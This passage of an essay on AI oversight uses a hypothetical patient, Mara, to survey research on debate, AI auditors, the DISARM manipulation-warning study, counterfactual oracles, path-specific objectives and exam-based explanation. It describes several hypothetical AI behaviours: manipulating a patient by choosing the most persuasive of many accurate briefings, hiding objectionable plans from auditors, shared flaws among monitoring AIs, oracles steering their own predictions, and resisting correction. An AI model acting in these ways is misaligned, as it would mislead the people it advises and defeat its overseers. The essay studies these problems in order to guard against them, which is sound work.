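| | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 with the help of GPT-4o, in 448 sessions of each kind. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Debate's advantage was about 15 points for the mainstream group. For the sceptics it was under 5 points, which could be chance.

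In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about unfamiliar science and technology, such as "mirror life". They deliberately recruited about as many people with false general beliefs about each topic as with true ones. Accuracy improved significantly with debate but not with a single adviser. The debate group started ten points lower, so the final figures understate how much more it learned.

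Requiring the single adviser to be wrong half the time matters a great deal to these comparisons. Rahman and colleagues' figures can be split by whether the adviser had the right answer. When it did, judges were right about 84% of the time, and when it didn't, about 37%. Debate's 70% falls in between. If an adviser argues for the right answer in a share *q* of cases, debate gives better results overall only when

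0.84*q* + 0.37(1 − *q*) < 0.70,

which means *q* below about 70%. An AI whose plans were good nine times out of ten would produce more correct verdicts by briefing Mara alone.

But Mara wants the clause mainly for the tenth plan. On these figures, if the AI alone briefed her, she would accept a bad plan 63% of the time. Adding a rival would lower this to 30%, but she would also wrongly refuse 30% of good plans instead of 16%. Whether a rival is worth adding depends on how much worse it is to accept a bad treatment than to miss a good one. For an irreversible treatment, a rival seems worth having even if the AI is usually right.

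Carro and colleagues also found that when groups of judges watched a debate and then voted without conferring, the group's accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. In groups that discussed the question after the debate, the discussion itself did not improve accuracy. Mara might learn something from how several independent advisers would vote, but the clause requires her own endorsement, which a majority of advisers can't give for her.

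All these judges were deciding whether a statement was true, which is only part of what Mara has to decide.

### Critics for AI judges

If a weaker AI could judge the debate, the check would cost much less and Mara wouldn't need to sit through it. Results for AI judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

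Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for why debate helps some AI judges and not others. One AI wrote a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic decided whether to agree with it. A weaker AI then judged whether the solution was correct. They didn't force anyone to defend an answer it thought was wrong. Compared with letting the first AI argue alone, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings of models and made no difference in two. (The score averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.)

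The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings where it failed, the judge did less checking when a critic was present and treated the critic's disagreement as one more opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is sensible.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A page of an auditor's objections attached to the AI's briefing might therefore do nearly as much good as a long argument. But a judge can work through a program to see whether a critic's counterexample breaks it, whereas Mara can't check for herself whether the treatment will blur her memories.

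Debate may also not be the best format for a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement together instead of debating. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this format, while stronger judges did slightly worse. If Mara is a weak judge of the treatment, she might prefer two AIs that tell her where they agree and why. But they may agree because they share a mistake, or because both would benefit if she said yes.

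A rival also needs to believe what it argues. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this effect. If the rival believes that Mara should have the treatment but is told to argue for refusal, it may argue weakly and make the AI's case look stronger than it is. When the AIs' beliefs are accurate, the effect favors the truth, but Mara then has less need of a rival.

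### Whether an auditor can recognise manipulation

An auditor who reads the briefing in advance has to predict how it will affect Mara. Paul Christiano, who proposed the pseudo-genie that predicts its user's answers, thinks that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing it. The argument is clearest when an attacker generates many messages and sends the one most likely to move the target. A defender who can predict the target equally well can also forecast that message's effect.

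He then supposes that the defender is an AI trying to work out what Mara would conclude after ideal deliberation, using her actual opinion as evidence. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, it can predict how the attacker's message will distort her opinion and allow for that. The attacker then can't push the AI's estimate in any direction the attacker could have predicted.

The argument implies that human auditors offer limited protection against an explainer's influence. A doctor can notice when a briefing omits a death rate. But if the AI chose among a hundred accurate briefings by forecasting the patient's response to each, a doctor who can't make those forecasts will see only that the briefing is accurate. By the same argument, AI auditors do better if they are about as capable as the explainer.

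Wei Dai, another alignment researcher, raised with Christiano the problem of conversations about ethics and philosophy, where nobody can reliably identify errors. A defender might see that a message will move someone towards a conclusion without knowing whether it does so by manipulation or good reasoning. Christiano accepted a version of this objection, since the defender sees only the draft the attacker chose and not the ones it rejected. But he expects the defender to notice after a few messages that the errors keep pushing in the same direction.

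Mara gets only one briefing, so her auditor can't compare it with others she has received. It could look for a pattern across thousands of other patients, or it could generate drafts of its own. Suppose it predicts her reactions as well as the explainer does, writes 99 briefings the way an honest explainer would, and ranks them with the original by their predicted effect on her. A briefing that nobody had selected for its effect would rank first about one time in a hundred. One that the AI had picked as the best of a hundred such drafts would rank first about half the time (100 in 199). Ranking first is therefore strong evidence of selection, but a lower rank doesn't rule it out. The test also requires the auditor to know how an honest explainer would write, which is part of what Dai doubts.

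The AI most likely to match the explainer's forecasts is the same model or a closely related one, and it would probably share the explainer's flaws. If the explainer doesn't realise how much Mara's memories matter to her, a copy won't object when the briefing leaves them out. If training has taught the explainer to value approval, the copy may value it too.

An experiment by Carro and colleagues suggests how shared flaws could spread through a panel of AI judges. They instructed some judges to hold true background beliefs and others to hold false ones, and let the panel discuss each debate. In panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges with true beliefs gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges with false beliefs adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Because the researchers planted these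 beliefs and also gave the mixed panels varied personas, the experiment isn't a direct test of auditors that naturally share flaws. It still favours using auditors from several developers and having them record their objections before they confer.

### Warnings during the conversation

Mara could also use a tool that flags manipulation during the briefing. Smith, Eslami and colleagues built one, an interface called DISARM, and tested it on 488 people (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 2026). All of them asked for advice from an AI with a secret harmful aim, such as steering them towards risky investments. About half used DISARM, which issued a warning after the AI's third reply and from then on labelled replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a label to see the manipulative phrase, how it might be influencing them and what hidden aim it might serve.

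On a scale from 0 to 100, people without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the AI's harmful belief, while people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. People with the interface also rated the AI as much less ethical and reliable. Their intention to follow its advice fell too, but by less than their trust did. Evidently, some people distrust an adviser and still plan to do what it recommends. This matters because the clause concerns what Mara does.

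In DISARM, however, the AI planned which tactic to use and which aim to serve before each reply, and the interface showed the user that plan, so nothing had to be detected. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either of them. The 78% is therefore an estimate of what accurate warnings could achieve, and nobody yet has a tool that can produce such warnings from a transcript.

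Every participant talked to a manipulative AI, so the experiment didn't test the effect of false alarms. If a detector also flagged honest briefings, Mara might learn to ignore it, or might refuse a treatment that was good for her. The result strongly supports giving auditors access to how the AI planned its briefing, which the no-aim reading of the clause already requires. But an AI that knows auditors will read its plans may stop writing down the parts they would object to.

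### Room to change her mind

If nobody can guarantee a verdict free of the explainer's influence, Mara could ask for one that she can take back. *Consent across power differentials*, an online essay, asks how to respect the wishes of someone you have a great deal of control over. Its example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each situation, and so can hardly avoid deciding what the child wants. The essay argues that a single round of information and agreement is too simple a model of consent, and that respecting people also means leaving them room for recourse and for realising things they couldn't have anticipated.

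Nobody can reverse Mara's treatment. Her clause could require the AI to look first for a plan she could undo, or to begin with a stage that wears off, such as a month on a weaker drug. She would then learn what dulled taste is like from eating instead of from the AI's description. If a slanted briefing led her to agree, she would live with the effects for a month instead of the rest of her life. Reversibility also protects her when every explainer was honest but wrong, while auditors and rival explainers may not.

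The essay's central worry applies to this fix too, since a powerful party can manipulate any indicator of whether it is respecting someone's wishes. If the AI's plan continues only while Mara is satisfied, the AI has a reason to make her feel satisfied. It could brief her before each review and remind her how much her joints used to hurt. It could also choose a treatment that makes her easier to please.

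Even without such a scheme, people often come to prefer what they have. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. A year from now Mara may sincerely say that she doesn't miss the old memories, because she no longer remembers what was in them. Before she starts, she could write down what would count as failure and ask someone other than the AI to test her memory every few months. That would catch losses she had thought to name. The right to withdraw will protect her best from harms she would mind no matter what anyone told her, such as constant pain, and least from changes in what she minds.

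## Removing the explainer's interest in the answer

Auditors, rivals and trial periods are all ways to contain an AI that gains something when Mara agrees. The fourth repair instead changes what the AI optimises, so that it gains nothing from her agreement and has no reason to look for the briefing that gets her to agree. The briefing will still influence Mara's verdict, but the AI won't have chosen it for that influence, so the repair satisfies the no-aim reading of the clause.

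There are several designs of this kind, and they exclude different things.

| Design | What raises the AI's score | What it excludes or penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Separate explainer | Mara's understanding of the plan | Her verdict |
| Counterfactual oracle | Accurate answers that nobody reads | Anything that happens because somebody read the answer |
| Path-specific objective | Good results, with her verdict held at a default | Gains from changing her verdict |
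| Do-nothing baseline | Good results | Moving her values from where they would otherwise have been |

### An explainer with nothing to sell

The simplest design uses two AIs. One proposes the treatment, and the other explains it and earns points for how well Mara can then predict its effects. The explainer gets the same score whether she says yes or no.

The explainer's score can easily end up depending on her verdict, though. If the designers check her predictions by waiting to see what happens to her, they can do so only if she has the treatment. An explainer that expects 8 points for an accepted plan and nothing for a refused one then has an interest in her saying yes. The designers would have to test her on something that doesn't depend on her decision, such as the results of earlier patients.

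The AI that proposes the treatment still benefits if she agrees. It can no longer choose the words, but it can look for treatments that sound good when somebody else describes them honestly. Suppose a treatment has four large benefits and thirty small drawbacks that together outweigh them. An honest explainer with time for the four most important facts might mention only the benefits.

### Answers that nobody reads

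*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. An oracle that earns points for being right can make its answers come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle with a lot of freedom in phrasing its answers might choose wording that makes a prediction self-fulfilling. People who ask about future risks instead want a warning that leads them to prevent what it predicts.

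The counterfactual oracle earns points only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the prediction. The rest of the time, the oracle gets zero and shuts down before anybody looks at what it wrote. Its reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity it has to predict, o is its answer, and I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule that gives the highest average score to an honest estimate, such as −(F − o)². The answer can't affect F in any case that counts, so the oracle does best by reporting what it expects F to be if nobody reads the answer.

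Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the correct counterfactual forecast is 6, but publishing it changes the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle that earned points for forecasts people had read would do best to forecast 10.5, because the profit would then be 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero in erasures but not in the cases where people saw its answers. This is the drawback of the design, since readers get a forecast for a slightly different situation in which nobody has read it.

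Mara could ask such an oracle how many of the next thousand patients in a trial will die within a year. The trial goes ahead whether or not anyone reads the answer, and a computer can count the deaths. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. People also shouldn't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

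But she can't usefully ask whether *she* will be glad she had the treatment. If she is relying on the oracle's answer to decide, then in an erasure she doesn't hear it, so she doesn't endorse the treatment and doesn't have it. The oracle would have to learn from an erasure in which she did have the treatment, and her clause prevents that.

A counterfactual oracle can therefore give Mara some trustworthy numbers, but someone has to choose the questions and turn the answers into a briefing. The oracle could instead predict the briefing that a panel of doctors would write. In an erasure, the panel would write its briefing without seeing the AI's version, and a simple program would measure how similar the two briefings were. The AI would gain nothing from Mara's reaction, though it would copy the doctors' habits, including any preference for talking about survivors.

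*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design in which erasures happen only in the model the AI uses for planning. Nobody has to throw away real answers, but the AI's model of a world without readers has to be accurate. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) applies a related idea to developers who want to correct an AI. The AI predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent corrections without penalty, then pursues that predicted reward one step at a time, so it gains nothing by actually preventing them. The method made AIs accept corrections in simple simulated worlds and also worked on language models when applied through the prompt. These results don't establish whether it would make an AI indifferent to a patient's verdict.

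Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the oracle to a short list of safe answers. This would help Mara little, because 18 yes-or-no choices can pick out any of the 190,080 briefings, and a single choice decides whether she hears about survivors or deaths. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions for this design are those where the oracle can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it, and whether Mara will endorse the treatment could well be such a question.

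### Cutting the path through Mara

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a method for AIs that do more than answer questions in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say how we want it to be and if deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Mara's verdict fits this description. Nobody wants to reward the AI for a yes or for a no, and an AI that tried to get a particular answer from her could probably get it.

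A small causal diagram shows where the AI's interest in her verdict comes from:

```
plan ───────────────────► health ───► AI's reward
                             ▲
briefing ───► verdict ───────┘
```

The briefing affects Mara's verdict, the verdict determines whether she has the treatment, and the treatment affects her health and so the reward. According to Farquhar and colleagues, an AI can have an incentive to control something as a means to its goal only if a chain of arrows runs from the AI's action, through that thing, to the reward. Mara's verdict meets this condition because the lower chain runs through it.

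A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the arrow from briefing to verdict were missing. For Mara, this would take three steps:

1. The designers choose a default briefing, such as a plain leaflet.
2. The AI estimates how likely she would be to agree after reading the leaflet.
3. It scores every briefing as though she would agree with that probability, whatever the briefing would really do to her.

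Suppose the AI assigns 9 points to her having the treatment. She would agree to it 40% of the time after the leaflet and 90% of the time after the most persuasive briefing. An ordinary AI would score the leaflet at 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 and the briefing at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. An AI with the path-specific objective would score both at 3.6.

Equal scores also mean the AI has no reason to brief her well. It might give her whichever briefing is easiest to write. The designers would have to add a reward for her understanding, and the briefing could then affect the reward without changing her verdict.

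The diagram is also missing an arrow from the plan to the verdict, which it needs because Mara will like some plans more than others. If the designers include that effect in the reward, the AI still has a reason to look for plans that she will readily accept. If they exclude it, the AI will propose whatever it thinks is best for her health, even if she is certain to refuse. Excluding it seems better for a clause that is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes, because she loses only some time when she refuses a proposal.

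Farquhar and colleagues suggest three kinds of default. Designers can simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, assume a rule for how the delicate thing changes by itself, or freeze it as it is now. Freezing would be useless here because Mara hasn't agreed to anything before the briefing, so every plan would score zero. The leaflet is an example of a trusted policy. Somebody has to write it, but its wording matters less than that of a set briefing, since Mara never has to read it.

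In a toy experiment, an AI tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which is worth 10 points, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, while the path-specific AI takes the long one. But if the path-specific AI knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short path. An AI like this wouldn't set out to mislead Mara, but if she agreed because she misunderstood something, nothing in the objective would make the AI correct her before it went ahead.

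The calculation is also difficult because experiments generally can't isolate the effect along one path when an interaction has several steps, as a conversation does. Designers have to rely on simulations or extra assumptions. They also have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

### Comparing her with a Mara left alone

A path-specific AI is indifferent to changing Mara's values. Max Harms's stopgap instead penalises the AI for moving her values away from what they would have been if it had done nothing.

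In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes objects that even plain, true information can change what a person wants. Mara now wants the treatment, which she might never have heard of if the AI had done nothing. Penalizing that change would discourage the AI from giving honest advice.

Harms replied in the comments that the penalty should apply to what people value for its own sake and not to their plans. The AI may tell him that a shop is closed, which changes his plan to go there. It shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering, unless it has to counteract some other pressure on his values. He also described taking a detour on his drive home because an accident had closed the road through a town. The news hadn't changed how he judged outcomes.

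This is a good answer to the objection as Byrnes first put it. Suppose Mara gives each extra healthy year 1 point and subtracts 2 points for each percentage point of risk of death. The treatment carries a 2% risk of death, so if she thinks it adds three years, she scores it at 3 − 2 × 2 = −1 and refuses. When the AI tells her the true figure is nine years, the score becomes 9 − 4 = 5 and she agrees. The points she assigns to years and deaths haven't changed, so the AI incurs no penalty.

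Now suppose the AI shows her an accurate film of one of the deaths, and she starts taking off 5 points for each percentage point of risk. Her score falls to 9 − 10 = −1 and she refuses. Harms's penalty would apply. But she would have had the same score if the film had instead convinced her that the risk was 5%, with her values unchanged. The AI can't tell from her verdict which of these happened. It would need to ask her more questions, and she may not know either.

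Byrnes partly conceded the point, adding a note that his objection might be overstated. But he studies AI that would work like a human brain, and he still has no idea how to give such an AI a motive that depends on such an abstract distinction.

Another problem, which Harms accepts, is that the baseline includes everything other people would have done to Mara. If a salesman would have persuaded her to want youth at any price, an AI that stopped him would be moving her values away from the baseline. Harms suggests comparing her only with how she would be if the AI did nothing for a moment, which would leave the AI freer to protect her. He has also since found a serious flaw in the larger formula that contained the penalty, though in the part that measures a person's power.

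### Which Mara the AI should serve

Protecting Mara's present values is only one option, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares it with others. The paper replaces the single fixed reward function in the usual mathematical model of an AI with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current state of mind. The AI's actions can change θ. One outcome can then have several scores, depending on which version of the person judges it.

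The main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one at −100, but it would turn him into a believer, and he would then rate each later one at +100. If the AI scores each moment by how Bob feels about it at the time, showing him three theories totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI converts him. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks have an objective much like this.

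If only Bob's initial preferences count, the AI leaves him alone. But if he starts out as a believer, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie wants at the start and then encourages his unhealthy ways of thinking, even though he would have come to question them.

Mara's treatment raises the same problem because it blurs memories. Suppose she would rate it −1 today and +5 next year, when she no longer knows what she has lost. An AI that serves next year's Mara has a reason to get her treated, but one that serves today's Mara doesn't, even if her rating comes from a fear she would get over after talking to a good doctor. If today's Mara and next year's Mara both have to approve, she won't be treated.

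Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each either leads to influence that people may not want or is so cautious that in many situations the only optimal choice is to do nothing. The mathematics may not even show whether influence is bad, since many people would approve if the AI were getting Bob to exercise instead, with the same numbers.

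Making the AI more short-sighted can help, because an AI that optimizes only for the next step wouldn't accept −100 now to change Bob. This would help less with Mara, because her verdict comes immediately after the briefing.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay describes a way to avoid picking one version of the person. He attributes the idea, with low confidence, to the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The AI considers every version of Mara that its actions might produce, and acts only if those versions approve on the whole. A film that made her grateful for having seen it would also need approval from versions of her who had seen something else. The outcome depends on how much weight each version gets, and the commenter expects the idea to fail for extremely intelligent AIs.

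That eight objectives failed doesn't prove that every objective will. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to treat someone who is changing. The results also matter less for an AI that only explains, because an AI rewarded for Mara's understanding doesn't have to decide whose preferences to satisfy.

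### Caring whether she understands

Byrnes also rejects the idea of an AI that gives people relevant information but has no stake in what they end up wanting, though he sees a lot of merit in it. He rejects it because he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover important truths and explain them to people. To explain something new and unintuitive, the AI has to notice where its listeners are confused and work out how to clear up the confusion. He expects an AI that doesn't care what they end up believing to be incomprehensible or unhelpful. But an AI that plans how to change people's beliefs will also change what they want, because beliefs and desires are entangled.

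Suppose Mara thinks the 2% risk of death applies every year. A good explainer would notice this and try different explanations until she understood that it applies once. The explainer would be steering her towards a particular state of mind, and could probably foresee that she would then be more likely to agree.

One commenter argues that the AI should aim for people to understand its evidence and arguments fully, but not for them to reach any particular conclusion. If they understand an argument and still dismiss it because of a bias, the AI should not press further. This seems right for Mara, and it is consistent with Byrnes's point that the explainer has to care about something in her head. Knowing when to stop is difficult, because an AI that treats every refusal as a sign of confusion will go on explaining until she says yes.

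Another commenter suggests testing whether an AI is counselling people or manipulating them by checking whether the outcome depends on who is listening. An auditor could do this by having the AI brief many patients with different priorities. If 20% of cautious patients and 80% of adventurous ones agree to the treatment, their values make a large difference. If the figures are 90% and 95%, something is probably wrong. The test would miss a slant that added ten points to both groups, because 30% and 90% also look reasonable.

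### An exam on the plan

In *True understanding comes from passing exams* (2017), Stuart Armstrong proposes using an exam to measure whether an explanation has produced understanding. The AI explains something to a person and is rewarded if she correctly answers one question drawn at random from an enormous list. The AI isn't told which question she will get, and there are too many to memorise, so its best strategy should be to help her understand.

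Many of the questions would be too technical for the person, so a second AI translates them into ordinary language. This AI has only the information the first AI had before the latest evidence came in, and it receives no information from her, so it can't give her the answers. Every question also appears in a negated form, so someone who always says "no" will be right only half the time. The exam can be rare and unannounced, since the first AI still has to prepare her for it every time.

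One question on Mara's exam might be whether more than five of the next 200 patients are likely to die of the treatment. (At 2%, the expected number is four.) The exam wouldn't include a question about whether she endorses the plan, so her verdict would have no direct effect on the reward.

She might still pass without understanding anything. A commenter suggests that the first AI could have her memorise a coded message as objects in an imaginary building (a memory palace). The second AI could then translate a technical question into asking whether the third object is a warm colour. Armstrong replies that the two AIs would need to coordinate exactly, and that designers might be able to disrupt this coordination. He isn't sure whether memorised data would do better than something like real understanding when there are billions of possible questions.

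A commenter on *humans as a truth channel*, an earlier version of the proposal, objects that nothing ties the explanation or the questions to reality. Armstrong sees the scheme as an attempt to define what it means for an AI to be trustworthy. He assumes that people can get an AI to report what its own model implies, and that making a human understand the report is harder. He may be right, but if the AI's model has the wrong death rate, Mara will pass by learning it.

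The choice of questions matters more for her. Under another copy of the essay, a commenter points out that most differences between what the AI used to believe and what it believes now may be insignificant to a human. Armstrong tentatively suggests having a third AI set difficult questions. In *Understanding the important facts* (2017), he asks how to get an AI to teach people facts such as whether there will still be free humans, rather than the air pressure in Antarctica. He thinks this might be possible because a definition of understanding also lets us define which statements make people more accurate.

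Suppose Mara's exam covers her twelve facts equally. If she has learned four and guesses the rest, she will answer a question correctly with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, whichever four she learned. The AI could teach her the four most flattering facts without losing anything. Giving more weight to questions about death and irreversibility would fix this, and Mara could set the weights herself before the briefing. The exam would still not detect a slanted account of the facts, as the experiments with slanted histories showed.

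### Influence that nobody chose

Even if all these designs worked, Mara's verdict would still depend on the briefing, because the wording can change it whatever the reason for choosing that wording. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, distinguishes an AI's incentive to influence something as a means to its goal from an incentive that includes the influence only as a side effect. Removing the first kind of incentive can leave side effects in place.

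Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition called stability, which requires that influence be unlikely to do harm when nobody aimed it at the delicate thing. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut when handled at random. Political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense because people hear arguments from many sides. Mara's beliefs about her treatment may be less so, because she hears about it mostly from one AI.

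Unaimed influence with no consistent direction is still much better than aimed influence. In the earlier example, an AI that chose the most promising of 100 briefings raised a patient's chance of saying yes by 10 percentage points. An AI that picked a briefing without regard to her verdict would not change that chance on average, although the result for any one patient would still vary.

But side effects can have a consistent direction. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated users who became more interested in whatever topics an AI recommended. Path-specific objectives reduced the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't eliminate it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often.

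An explainer rewarded only for accuracy can do similar damage. When Mara chose between the slot machine's two levers, she thought they paid 1 and 2 on average, but the true figures were 1/2 and 2/3. Suppose she has time to learn about only one lever. Learning about lever 1 would remove an error of 1/2, and learning about lever 2 would remove an error of 4/3, so the explainer will show her lever 2. She then switches to lever 1, the worse lever, as before, even though the explainer had no interest in her choice.

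Scoring her estimate of the *difference* between the levers doesn't help. Lever 2 really pays 1/6 more. After learning about lever 2, she thinks it pays 1/3 less, an error of 1/2. After learning about lever 1, she would think lever 2 pays 3/2 more, an error of 4/3. The explainer still does best by showing her lever 2. The designers could change that by giving the explainer points when she picks the better lever. Which lever is better is a question of fact, but for Mara's treatment, they would be rewarding the explainer for the verdict that somebody else thinks she should reach.
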